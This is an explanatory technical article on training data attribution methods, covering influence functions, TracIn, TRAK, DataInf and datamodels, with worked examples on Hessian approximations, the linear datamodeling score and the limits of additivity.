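# Scalable training data attribution with datamodels, TRAK and DataInf

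## What training data attribution measures

Given a trained model and one of its outputs, training data attribution assigns each training example a number that estimates how much the example contributed to that output. People use these numbers to find mislabeled data, choose data for the next model and debug wrong answers. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) also lists crediting and paying the people who hold rights in the data as uses.

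Methods differ most in how much retraining they need. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) estimates attribution scores by regression on many thousands of networks, each trained on a random part of the data. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) needs only a handful of trained networks and, for each example, a gradient reduced to fewer dimensions. *DataInf* (Kwon, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a closed-form formula for large models fine-tuned through a small set of added weights.

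### The counterfactual question

Training data attribution estimates what a model would have output on a query if some of its training examples had been absent. The query is the input and output that someone wants to trace to training examples. The direct way to find out is to delete the examples, retrain the model and check its output on the query.

Comparing the two runs requires a single number from each, given by a model output function $f(z;\theta)$ of a query $z$ and the model's parameters $\theta$. One natural choice is the loss, which for a classifier is usually $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Ilyas and colleagues use the correct-class margin, which is the model's raw score (logit) for the correct class minus its highest raw score for any other class. Park and colleagues use the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. At $p = 0.9$, the loss is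 about 0.11 and the log-odds about 2.2. As the model improves on the query, the loss falls while the margin and the log-odds rise, which causes some confusion over signs later.

The smallest counterfactual removes one example. Write $f(S)$ for the output after training on the full set $S$. The leave-one-out effect of example $z_i$ is then

$$f(S) - f(S \setminus z_i),$$

the output with everything present minus the output of a model retrained without $z_i$. Getting this exactly for every example takes one retraining per example, so 50,000 trainings for CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark with 50,000 small training images.

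Apart from the compute it requires, the leave-one-out effect is hard to measure because training a neural network is partly random. The starting weights and the order of the data vary, so two runs on identical data can differ by more than removing one example would explain. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) therefore defines an expected leave-one-out score, which averages over that randomness. In an experiment in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), researchers retrained a small network on a dataset about concrete with different single examples removed. The spread of outputs was nearly the same whichever example was missing, and results from single runs had close to zero correlation with the predicted effects. The averages over a very large number of runs did differ slightly, in the way the researchers' method predicted, so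 the effect exists, but retraining only once per example would mostly measure noise.

### Additivity

Most uses of attribution involve groups of examples: all the documents from one publisher, say, or the 200 images that matter most for a prediction. Nearly every method handles groups by addition. If $\tau_i$ is the score of example $i$, the predicted output of a model trained on a subset $S'$ is

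$$g(S') = \sum_{z_i \in S'} \tau_i ,$$

give or take a constant. Datamodels assume this form openly. Influence functions, which come next, assume it implicitly, because they approximate the output as a linear function of the weights on the training examples.

Adding up leave-one-out effects can give a badly wrong estimate of the effect of removing several examples together. Suppose a training set holds two identical copies of the only example that teaches some fact, and let the output be 1 if the model has learned the fact and 0 if it hasn't. Removing either copy alone changes nothing, so both leave-one-out effects are 0 and so is their sum, but removing both copies drops the output from 1 to 0. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, criticize leave-one-out as a target because it misses the influence of copies and near copies,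 which are common in large datasets.

Defining the score as each copy's average effect over random subsets that contain half the data fixes this case. A copy's effect is 1 when the other copy is absent, which happens about half the time, and 0 otherwise. Each copy therefore scores about 0.5, and the two scores add up to 1, which is the correct effect of the pair. The sum is an approximation, because the linear prediction is off on subsets that contain exactly one copy. Methods that train on random subsets have this advantage over methods that start from the full training set and perturb one example.

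### The influence function

Influence functions come from robust statistics. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought them to deep learning to approximate leave-one-out effects without retraining. The method uses calculus to work out how the trained parameters would change if a training example's weight changed slightly.

Let $\theta^\star$ be the parameters that minimize the average training loss $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j L(z_j,\theta)$. Now add $\epsilon L(z_i,\theta)$ to that objective. At the new minimum the gradient of the whole objective must again be zero, and differentiating this condition with respect to $\epsilon$ gives

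$$\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_i,\theta^\star),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Deleting the example amounts to setting $\epsilon = -1/n$. By the chain rule, the output on the query then changes by roughly

$$\frac{1}{n}\;\nabla_\theta f(z;\theta^\star)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(z_i,\theta^\star).$$

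That is the influence function, up to the factor $1/n$ and a sign, both of which vary between papers.

A one-parameter example shows the approximation's error. Fitting a single number $\theta$ to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10 by minimizing half the average squared error gives the mean, $\theta = 4$, and the Hessian is 1. The gradient of the loss on the last point is $4 - 10 = -6$, so the formula predicts that deleting this point moves $\theta$ by $-6/4 = -1.5$. The true move is $-2$, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2. The formula is derived for an infinitesimal change in a point's weight, and deleting one point in four is a large change. With 1,000 points, the predicted move would be 0.1% smaller than the true one.

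The training gradient $\nabla L(z_i)$ gives the direction and strength of the example's pull on the parameters. The pull is weak for an example the model already fits well and strong for an outlier with high loss. The query gradient $\nabla f(z)$ shows which parameter changes would alter the output in question. The inverse Hessian converts the pull into a parameter change. The parameters move less in directions where the loss on the rest of the data rises steeply, and Koh and Liang describe the Hessian as measuring this resistance. For example, a pull of strength 1 moves the parameters by 0.1 along a direction with curvature 10, and by 10 along a direction with curvature 0.1.

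Koh and Liang checked the formula against actual retraining for logistic regression on handwritten digits. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely across the 500 most influential training points. Logistic regression suits the theory because its loss has a single minimum. Neural networks fit the theory less well. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) explains that a large network usually has many equally good optima, so $H$ may have no inverse, and that in practice people stop training before reaching an optimum, so $H$ may have negative eigenvalues.

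### Replacing the Hessian

The usual remedy is to replace $H$, the Hessian of the network's loss, with the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$, which combines the first derivatives of the network's outputs with the curvature of the loss as a function of those outputs. $G$ has no negative eigenvalues as long as the loss is convex in the outputs, as cross-entropy and squared error are. The Hessian is exactly $H = G + R$, where the remainder $R$ contains the second derivatives of the network, weighted by how wrong its outputs are. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) lists the conditions under which $R$ becomes negligible, including a near-perfect fit to every training example and a very wide network.

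For cross-entropy there is a further simplification. $G$ then equals the Fisher information matrix, which one can write using first derivatives only. Take the gradient $g$ of the loss on one example, form the outer product $gg^\top$ (a square matrix whose entries are all the pairwise products of the entries of $g$), and average over the examples and over labels drawn from the model's own predictions. Kwon and colleagues go one step further and use the labels actually in the training set:

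$$\hat G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n g_i\, g_i^\top .$$

The attraction is obvious, since the per-example gradients $g_i$ are needed for the scores anyway and no second derivative appears.

Using the recorded labels instead of labels drawn from the model's predictions can distort the approximation to the Hessian. Take a two-class logistic regression that gives probability 0.9 to the correct label of an example with input $x$. The example's true contribution to the Hessian is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ times $xx^\top$. If the label is drawn from the model's predictions, the squared-gradient factor is 0.01 with probability 0.9 and 0.81 with probability 0.1, which averages to the correct 0.09. With the recorded label alone, the factor is 0.01, which is nine times too small, and at a probability of 0.99 it would be 99 times too small. Examples that the model fits well therefore contribute almost nothing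 to the matrix. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) warns, in the setting of optimization, that the version with recorded labels need not capture any useful second-order information. TRAK partly avoids this problem because it sums outer products of the gradients of the model output, which don't shrink as the fit improves. It then weights every example equally, a simplification that Park and colleagues found made little difference to the scores.

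Hong and colleagues found that closer approximations to the Hessian consistently gave better influence scores in small networks that classify 8 by 8 pixel digits. Better approximations could easily have made no difference, because much else in the derivation fails for neural networks. The result is decent evidence that curvature matters for attribution, though the networks were far smaller than any language model.

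### Damping

Neither $G$ nor $\hat G$ solves the problem of inversion. Each outer product $gg^\top$ has rank one, so it captures curvature along a single direction, and an average over $n$ examples covers at most $n$ directions. For a model with a million parameters and 10,000 training examples, $\hat G$ has zero curvature in at least 990,000 directions, so inverting it would require dividing by zero.

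Damping adds a small positive number $\lambda$ to every diagonal entry of the curvature matrix. A direction with curvature $s$ then gets the factor $1/(s+\lambda)$, and a flat one gets $1/\lambda$. Directions that the training data barely constrain can dominate the scores if $\lambda$ is tiny, while a huge $\lambda$ gives every direction nearly the same factor, so curvature has little effect. Kwon and colleagues set $\lambda$ for each layer to a tenth of that layer's average squared gradient entry.

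Damping also changes what the formula estimates. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) proves that, once the network is linearized, the damped Gauss-Newton version exactly computes a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function. This function describes how the current model, whether or not it has finished training, responds to a shift in the weight on one example while a penalty keeps the parameters and the outputs on the other training data close to their current values. It is well defined for ordinary neural networks, but it describes a small adjustment to an existing model, and retraining from scratch may produce a very different one. The approximations that make influence computable on a large network therefore move it away from the retraining effect it was meant to estimate, and only comparison with retrained models can show how far.

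### Dropping curvature: the gradient dot product and TracIn

The option that needs the least computation is to replace the Hessian with the identity matrix. This leaves the gradient dot product, $\nabla f(z)^\top \nabla L(z_i)$, which the DataInf paper calls "Hessian-free". The damped formula also approaches this dot product as $\lambda$ grows, apart from a constant factor.

Koh and Liang illustrate the effect of leaving out the inverse Hessian with a logistic regression that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of any two images is never negative either. Without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 therefore appears helpful for a test 7, and every training 1 appears harmful. With it, many training 7s turn out to be harmful, for instance when the model treats them as very different from the test image.

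TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues, gives the dot product a justification of its own. In one step of gradient descent on example $z_i$ with learning rate $\eta_t$, the parameters move by $-\eta_t \nabla L(z_i,\theta_t)$. To first order, the loss on the query therefore drops by

$$\eta_t\, \nabla L(z,\theta_t)^\top \nabla L(z_i,\theta_t).$$

Summing these drops over every step that used $z_i$ gives the example's share of the total fall in the query's loss during training. The calculation doesn't require the model to be at an optimum, and it doesn't involve inverting a matrix. It measures something different from leave-one-out, because it counts what the model learned while training on an example even if the model would have learned the same thing from a duplicate later.

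Replaying every step is impractical, so the working version sums over a few saved checkpoints, copies of the parameters that engineers store during training:

$$\text{TracIn}(z_i,z) = \sum_{t \in \text{checkpoints}} \eta_t\, \nabla L(z_i,\theta_t)^\top \nabla L(z,\theta_t).$$

Garima and colleagues tested TracIn by corrupting 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels and ranking each training example by its influence on itself, using only last-layer gradients. The first 20% of the TracIn ranking contained more than 80% of the corrupted examples, compared with less than half for influence functions and one other method.

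*Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) reports that many people simplify further by using only the final checkpoint. This saves a lot of computation, but the final checkpoint is probably a poor choice because the loss has flattened and the gradients are small by the end of training. In Garima and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, a single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step calculation than the final one did. Another common change is to divide each gradient by its length, which turns the dot product into a cosine similarity, so that a few outliers with very large gradients don't top every list of influential examples.

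### The size of the matrix, and LoRA

Some methods drop curvature, even though it helps, mostly because the curvature matrix is so large. It has one row and one column for each parameter, so a model with a billion parameters, small by current standards, has a matrix with $10^{18}$ entries. Storing them at four bytes each would take four exabytes, or four million one-terabyte drives. The work of inverting the matrix grows with the cube of the number of parameters.

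Koh and Liang avoid storing the matrix by computing the product $H^{-1}\nabla f(z)$ iteratively, once per query, and then taking its dot product with every training gradient. Other methods keep only the blocks of the matrix that belong to single layers and ignore interactions between layers. But each training example still has a gradient a billion numbers long, which takes up four gigabytes, so a million examples would fill four petabytes. TRAK uses random projection to shrink the gradients. It multiplies each one by a random matrix, giving a far shorter vector with roughly the same dot products.

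Another option is to train fewer parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a popular method of fine-tuning, the further training that fits a general model to a particular job. It freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, alongside a frozen weight matrix $W$, so that the layer uses $W + BA$. The assumption is that the change a model needs during fine-tuning is simple enough for a low-rank product to express.

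Fully training a layer with a 4096 by 4096 weight matrix means adjusting 16,777,216 numbers. With LoRA at rank 8, $B$ is 4096 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 4096, so only $2 \times 4096 \times 8 = 65{,}536$ numbers are trained, a 256th as many. The layer's block of the curvature matrix shrinks by a factor of $256^2$, from about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ entries (more than a petabyte) to about 4.3 billion (17 gigabytes). Inverting a block of that size for every layer of a large model is no longer out of the question, but it still takes a lot of computation, which DataInf is designed to avoid.

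Gradients with respect to the adapter matrices $A$ and $B$ describe only how the fine-tuning examples shaped the adapter. The effects of the original training data are in the frozen weights, so these gradients don't capture them.

### Checking scores against retrained models

Because attribution scores rely on so many approximations, they need testing against real training runs. Park and colleagues proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS), now a common measure for this. Computing it involves drawing random subsets of the training set, all of the same size, and training a model on each. For a given query, the attribution method predicts each model's output by adding up the scores of the examples in its subset. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, which compares only their rank order.

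Suppose four training examples have scores $a = 2$, $b = 1$, $c = 0$ and $d = -1$, and someone retrains the model on four subsets of two examples each.

| Training subset | Predicted output | Output after retraining | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 3 | 2.8 | 1 | 1 |
| a, c | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| b, c | 1 | 1.9 | 3 | 2 |
| b, d | 0 | 0.2 | 4 | 4 |

The two middle subsets come out in the wrong order. Their ranks differ by 1 each, so the squared differences sum to 2, and Spearman's formula gives

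$$1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{4\,(4^2-1)} = 0.8 .$$

A perfect ordering would score 1, and random predictions would score about 0 on average. Only the order counts, so predictions of 30, 20, 10 and 0 would also have scored 0.8. This allows comparison between methods whose attribution scores are in different units.

In their experiments, Park and colleagues drew 100 subsets, each half the size of the training set. They trained five models on each subset and averaged the five outputs to reduce noise from random seeds, then averaged the LDS over 2,000 queries. The test therefore requires 500 trained models, which is feasible for a small image classifier but not for pretraining a large language model. The score also has other weaknesses, which matter when methods disagree.

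### Which sign means helpful

TRAK and DataInf both estimate the effect of giving a training example more weight, but their scores have opposite signs. TRAK measures the effect on the log-odds of the correct class, so an example that helps the model get a query right has a positive score. DataInf measures the effect on validation loss, so a helpful example has a negative score because it lowers the loss.

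| Score | Number it explains | A helpful example scores |
|---|---|---|
| Datamodels | correct-class margin | positive |
| TRAK | log-odds of the correct class | positive |
| TracIn | reduction in loss during training | positive |
| Influence on the loss, Koh and Liang | loss, as the example's weight rises | negative |
| DataInf | validation loss, as the example's weight rises | negative |

Papers can differ even on the sign of the same formula. Koh and Liang differentiate the query's loss with respect to the training example's weight, which gives the formula a minus sign. Sindlinger et al. and Hong et al. consider removing the example and omit the minus sign, so a positive score means the query's loss would rise without the example.

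TRAK has no minus sign either, because the gradient of the loss equals $-(1-p)$ times the gradient of the log-odds, and this minus cancels the one in the up-weighting formula. Anyone comparing methods has to match their signs first, because a reversed sign turns an LDS of 0.8 into −0.8. Sorting scores from highest to lowest puts TRAK's most helpful examples at the top and DataInf's at the bottom.

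## Datamodels: learning from thousands of retrained networks

Influence functions only estimate the effect of retraining, whereas Ilyas and colleagues retrain networks hundreds of thousands of times on random subsets of the data. They then fit a simple formula, called a datamodel, to the results. Given a list of training examples, the datamodel predicts what a network trained on them would output for one particular query.

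### The procedure

Take a training set $S$ of $n$ examples and a query $z$.

1. Choose a fraction $\alpha$, such as 0.5, and draw $m$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training set, each with exactly $\alpha n$ examples.
2. Train a new network on each subset, always with the same architecture and settings.
3. Run every network on the query and record its correct-class margin, $f(S_j)$.
4. Write each subset as a membership vector $\mathbf{1}_{S_j}$, with a 1 for every training example in the subset and a 0 for every other one.
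5. Find the weights $\tau$ and the intercept $b$ that minimize

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(b+\tau^\top \mathbf{1}_{S_j}-f(S_j)\bigr)^2+\gamma\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\tau_i| .$$

The first term is ordinary least squares. The second is an L1 penalty of strength $\gamma$, which shrinks all the weights and makes the small ones exactly zero. Statisticians call this combination the lasso.

The weight $\tau_i$ is the attribution score of training example $i$. With four training examples, the subset containing the first and third has the membership vector $(1,0,1,0)$, and the predicted margin is $b+\tau_1+\tau_3$. The regression does not use the pixels or labels of the training images. Ilyas and colleagues hold out some of the subsets to choose $\gamma$ and to test the finished datamodel.

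Each network starts from different random weights, so the scores describe how networks trained this way tend to behave. They therefore can't fully explain why one particular network made an error.

### Margins, sparse weights and a shared pool

The margin is a more useful output to record than whether the network classifies the query correctly. For more than 30% of the CIFAR-10 test images, either every network was right or every network was wrong, so correctness gives the regression nothing to explain, while the margin still varies.

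The margin also suits least squares better, because least squares works best when repeated outputs are normally distributed. Ilyas and colleagues trained 200 networks on the same subset and tested, for each image, whether the 200 outputs looked normally distributed. Correctness, the probability of the correct class, and the loss failed the test for almost every image, while the margins were consistent with a normal distribution. The researchers treat normality as a rule of thumb, since a regression can work without it.

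Duplicated examples show that the linear form can't be right in general, but it keeps the number of unknowns manageable. A formula with a term for every pair of CIFAR-10 training images would have about 1.25 billion unknowns.

The L1 penalty reflects an expectation that most training images don't matter for a given query. Fitting to 10,000 networks with a well-chosen penalty gave better predictions on new subsets than fitting to 300,000 networks without one. With 10,000 networks, there are five times as many weights as observations, so plain least squares wouldn't have a unique solution.

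Training a network on a subset doesn't depend on the query, so the same networks can be used for every query. Ilyas and colleagues recorded each network's margins on all 10,000 test images and 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, then fitted 60,000 regressions, one per image. They only needed to keep the membership vectors and the margins.

When the query is itself a training image, its datamodel is fitted only to networks whose subsets excluded that image. A network that has trained on an image will probably classify it correctly whatever other images it trained on, so those runs help little in measuring the other images' influence. At $\alpha=0.5$, this rule excludes about half the networks.

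### A regression on four examples

Take four training examples whose true weights are $a=2$, $b=1$, $c=0$ and $d=-1$. Suppose that outputs are exactly additive, that training has no randomness and that the true intercept is zero. The six subsets of size two then give these outputs:

| Subset | a, b | a, c | a, d | b, c | b, d | c, d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

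A simple way to estimate a training example's effect is to compare the average output of networks trained on subsets that contain it with the average output of networks trained on subsets that don't.

| Example | True weight | Mean with it | Mean without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| b | 1 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| c | 0 | 0.67 | 1.33 | −0.67 |
| d | −1 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

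The difference for $b$ is 0.67 although its true weight is 1, and $c$ appears harmful although it has no effect. This happens because, at a fixed subset size, leaving an example out means including another example instead. The comparison therefore measures each weight minus the average of the other weights, which for $b$ is $1-\frac{2+0-1}{3}=0.67$.

Regression with an intercept can't fully repair this. If we add 1 to every weight, giving 3, 2, 1 and 0, and lower the intercept from 0 to −2, the prediction for every subset of size two stays the same. Data from such subsets therefore determine the differences between weights, but not a constant added to all of them. That constant affects predictions for other subset sizes, including the full set. For removing $a$ and $b$ from the full set, the original weights predict a drop of 3 and the new ones a drop of 5.

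The L1 penalty supplies the missing constant by assumption. If the penalty doesn't apply to the intercept, it is smallest when the constant added to all the weights makes their median zero. That constant is correct if most training images have no effect on the query. The penalty doesn't settle the four-example case, where it is the same for the weights 2, 1, 0, −1 and 1, 0, −1, −2. For another purpose, Ilyas and colleagues removed up to 2,560 CIFAR-10 images with zero weight and retrained. The margins barely changed, so the constant seems to be about right.

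Including each example independently with probability $\alpha$ would avoid the problem, because the subsets would then vary in size.

### Empirical influence and Shapley values

Researchers used differences in means on neural networks before datamodels existed. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, took correctness as the output and estimated the influence of training image $i$ on a query as

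$$P(\text{correct}\mid i \in S_j)-P(\text{correct}\mid i\notin S_j).$$

This quantity is called the empirical influence. Feldman and Zhang were looking for training images that networks memorize, and they found that many of these images noticeably improve accuracy on similar-looking test images. Training each network on half the data gives the most precise estimate for a given number of networks, because each image is then in half of the training subsets. Larger subsets bring the estimate closer to the leave-one-out effect on the full training set.

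Ilyas and colleagues argue that, with half-size subsets and unlimited networks, empirical influence equals the least-squares weights up to a scale factor. Their proof inverts a matrix that has no inverse when the subset size is fixed, for the same reason that the weights in the four-example case were ambiguous. The result holds if we choose the equally good solution whose weights have the smallest sum of squares. In the example, those weights are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, and multiplying them by 4/3 gives the four differences in means.

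With a finite number of networks, the two methods perform very differently. Ilyas and colleagues changed one component at a time and measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs on CIFAR-10, averaged over the test images.

| Estimator | Networks | Output recorded | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 25,000 | correctness | 0.028 |
| Difference in means | 100,000 | correctness | 0.053 |
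| Difference in means | 100,000 | margin | 0.213 |
| Lasso | 100,000 | margin | 0.320 |

Switching to margins quadrupled the correlation, and using the lasso raised it by another 50%. Empirical influence could still serve its original purpose of finding the few largest effects, which is easier than predicting a network's output from thousands of small ones.

The Shapley value is a related score from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. Applied to data, it is the average change in the output when an example is added to a random set of the others, with every set size equally likely. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) connect it to random-subset regression in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*. For each subset, they draw a probability and include each example with that probability. If the probability is drawn uniformly between 0 and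 1, all subset sizes are equally likely and the average effect is exactly the Shapley value. A datamodel at $\alpha=0.5$, by contrast, measures effects only in training sets of about half the full size.

The number of trainings needed to compute Shapley values exactly doubles with each additional example. Lin and colleagues show that a lasso regression needs only on the order of $k\log n$ trainings if at most $k$ of the $n$ examples matter.

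### Choosing the fraction

The effect of $\alpha$ on the scores is clearest when the data are redundant. Suppose there are ten copies of an example, any one of which is enough to teach the network a fact, and the output is 1 if the network has learned the fact and 0 otherwise. If each copy is included independently with probability $\alpha$, adding one copy changes the output only when the other nine are absent, which happens with probability $(1-\alpha)^9$.

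| Score | Each copy | Sum of the ten | True effect of removing all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average effect at $\alpha=0.5$ | 0.002 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Average effect at $\alpha=0.1$ | 0.39 | 3.9 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

Random halves of the training set give the right total with two copies but miss nearly all of it with ten. Subsets containing a tenth of the training set overshoot the total. The Shapley values add up correctly because, by definition, they sum over the whole training set to the difference between training on everything and training on nothing. Average effects over subsets drawn in other ways need not sum to this difference.

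Real networks show similar redundancy. Lin and colleagues added poisoned images, planted to cause a particular error, to CIFAR-10. They then tracked the network's confidence in the wrong label for a poisoned test image. Removing a random half of the training data did not change that confidence. The effect of the data appeared only in subsets containing roughly 10% to 50% of the training set.

Ilyas and colleagues give the example of an ordinary photograph of a plane against a blue sky. Large subsets always contain plenty of similar photographs, so the margin hardly varies and no single image gets much weight. Small subsets sometimes contain none of them, which lets the regression spread their combined effect over the individual images. Small subsets are a problem for an unusual query that depends on three or four training images, because they rarely contain those images.

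They checked this reasoning in a simulation with 125 data points and 150 yes-or-no features. The model was a linear regression, fast enough to refit a million times. Datamodels with a high $\alpha$ best predicted the effect of removing all points with a rare feature, and a lower $\alpha$ worked better for common features.

So no single fraction is correct for every use. A low $\alpha$ also means studying less accurate networks. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93% with all the data, 90% with half and 72% with a tenth.

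### How well the predictions hold up

The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and Functional Map of the World (FMoW), a set of satellite images labeled with 62 kinds of land use. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and 150,000 on random halves of FMoW. Including the networks trained with other values of $\alpha$, the total was about four million.

For CIFAR-10, they tested the datamodels on new random halves of the training set, training 100 networks on each and averaging the margins. The correlation between predicted and averaged margins was above 0.99. That figure pools many test images, and the intercept alone can capture that some images are easier than others. Plots for single images also show a clear linear relationship, so the weights do predict some of the variation between subsets. The 0.32 in the earlier table is much lower because it compares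 subsets for one image at a time, and presumably also because it uses the noisy outputs of single networks.

Training more networks reduces the prediction error until it approaches a floor set by the randomness of training. The error levels off only with far more networks than researchers usually train to estimate empirical influence. For those estimates, they often train fewer networks than there are training images.

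Removing chosen images from the full training set is a harder test, because the regression was fitted only to random subsets of one size. For each of 300 CIFAR-10 test images, Ilyas and colleagues removed groups of 10 to 1,280 training images. They chose some groups by datamodel weight and others by influence functions, TracIn or similarity in a network's internal features. They retrained up to 20 times per group to average out noise. Predicted and actual changes in margin correlated at 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on FMoW. These correlations are stronger evidence than the 0.99, because subtracting the full-data margin removes differences between easy and hard images.

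The same experiment shows how few images some predictions depend on. For about half of the 300 test images, removing a specific set of roughly 200 training images, 0.4% of the data, made the average margin negative, so networks typically misclassified the image. (The paper gives the threshold as under 200 in one place and as 250 or fewer in another.) For a fifth of the images, removing fewer than 40 was enough, while the best rival method needed more than 600 removals to do the same. These numbers are upper bounds, because a smaller set that the datamodel missed could also work. Mislabeling took even fewer images. For half of the test images, giving 35 chosen training images the most likely wrong label was enough to flip the prediction.

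Ilyas and colleagues also looked for conditions where the predictions fail. When they removed up to 10,240 images, a fifth of the training set, the actual effects scattered more widely around the predictions, but the correlation stayed high. The correlation fell somewhat when they removed groups of images that influence functions or TracIn scored as harmful. Datamodels fitted to one architecture still predicted the effects of removals on a larger one, ResNet-18, but somewhat less accurately.

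Datamodels tend to give large weights to training images that look like the query, so they are useful for finding test images that have near-copies in the training set. Nine crowd workers compared each CIFAR-10 test image with ten training images chosen by its datamodel. For about 10% of the test images, more than half of the workers said that one of the ten showed the same scene. FMoW images come with geographic coordinates, so matches could be checked without human judgment. About 20% of FMoW test images lie within a quarter of a mile of a training image, and datamodels found more of these pairs than a search for similar features in a trained network. Accuracy on either test set therefore partly measures recognition of scenes the network has already seen.

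### Why a linear formula can work

Ilyas and colleagues admit that they have little theoretical justification for using a linear approximation for a process as complicated as training a network. Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) provide a partial justification in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*. They treat the averaged output as a function of $n$ binary variables, which indicate whether each training example is included. Each example is included independently with probability $\alpha$, which differs slightly from drawing subsets of a fixed size.

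Let $x_i$ be 1 if example $i$ is present and 0 if not, and rescale it to $u_i=(x_i-\alpha)/s$ with $s=\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$, so that $u_i$ has mean 0 and variance 1. Any function of the switches, however complicated, is then exactly

$$f = c_0+\sum_i c_i u_i+\sum_{i<j}c_{ij}u_iu_j+\cdots,$$

with further terms for triples and larger groups. The terms are uncorrelated with one another, so the best linear fit simply keeps the constant and the single-example terms and drops the rest. Its mean squared error is the sum of the squares of all the dropped coefficients.

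The best linear weight is $\tau_i=c_i/s$. Saunshi and colleagues prove that this weight also equals the average effect of adding example $i$ to a random subset, at any $\alpha$, even when the true function is far from linear. An L1 penalty moves every weight toward zero by the same amount, and any weight smaller in magnitude than that amount becomes zero.

The earlier case of a fact taught by two identical copies makes a convenient check. With $\alpha=0.5$, each $u_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the expansion is

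$$f=0.75+0.25\,u_1+0.25\,u_2-0.25\,u_1u_2 .$$

Each weight is $0.25/0.5=0.5$, as before. With the best intercept, the linear fit predicts 1.25 with both copies, 0.75 with one and 0.25 with neither. The true values are 1, 1 and 0, so every prediction is off by 0.25. The mean squared error is therefore $0.25^2=0.0625$, the square of the dropped coefficient.

The results so far describe the best linear fit but don't explain why the dropped terms should be small for real networks. Saunshi and colleagues address this using noise stability, which measures how well the outputs agree when two training sets overlap slightly more than chance. At $\alpha=0.5$, two subsets share about 55% of their examples if the correlation between an example's inclusion in one and its inclusion in the other is $\rho=0.1$. A term for a group of $k$ examples contributes to the agreement in proportion to $\rho^k$. If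 the average product of the two outputs is a fraction $h$ of the average squared output, then the dropped terms make up at most $(1-h)/(1-\rho^2)$ of the average squared output. With $h=0.95$ and $\rho=0.1$, that is about 5%. High stability is plausible because two large random samples of the same data should produce networks that behave alike.

Measuring stability at several values of $\rho$ and fitting a polynomial gives an estimate of the size of the dropped terms without fitting a datamodel. The number of networks this requires training doesn't depend on the size of the training set. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, with networks trained on about 5,000 images each, the dropped terms made up less than 10% of the average squared output for almost half of the 1,000 test images. The fit was worst for images near the decision boundary, where the average margin is close to zero.

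The evidence is weaker than it appears, because the average squared output includes the constant $c_0^2$. Suppose a query has an average margin of 6 with a standard deviation of 1 across subsets. The constant accounts for $36/37$ of the total, so the dropped terms can't exceed 3% even if none of the variation is linear. This probably also explains part of the poor fit near the boundary, where the constant is small. In the duplicate example, the dropped term is 8% of the average squared output but a third of the variance. The retraining experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, which measure changes in the margin, are still the better reason to trust a linear formula.

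### Where additivity fails

Saunshi and colleagues also show that the sum of individual effects can greatly underestimate a group's effect. In their example, a network classifies a query correctly only if its training set contains more than half of a set of related examples. Suppose there are five such examples, each present with probability 0.9. One example changes the outcome only when exactly two of the other four are present, so its average effect is about 0.05. Adding the effects of three examples, after allowing for the chance that each was already absent, predicts that deleting them lowers the probability of success by about 0.13. Deleting all three actually lowers it from 0.99 to zero. The shortfall can grow exponentially with the size of the group.

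The margin helps here because log-odds can keep growing after the probability levels off near 1, where the contribution of each further example is hidden. If the probability is a sigmoid function of the number of related examples, its log-odds are exactly linear in that number, so the examples' contributions add exactly. Saunshi and colleagues prove this for a function they chose to have that shape, which explains why margins could work better but doesn't show that real networks follow the pattern. A second copy of an image probably adds less to the margin than the first did. Where that happens, each linear weight averages an example's effect over training subsets with different numbers of copies, and the sum for a group of near-duplicates will depend on $\alpha$ much as it did with the ten copies.

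### The cost of retraining

Training one CIFAR-10 network on half the data takes 17 seconds on an A100, a data-center GPU. A machine with eight of them trains about 40,000 networks a day, so the 300,000 networks take 7.5 days. The regressions also need a lot of computation. Standard lasso software ran out of memory or took too long, and an existing GPU program needed several hours for each datamodel. Ilyas and colleagues therefore wrote a solver that fits the datamodels for the whole test set at once.

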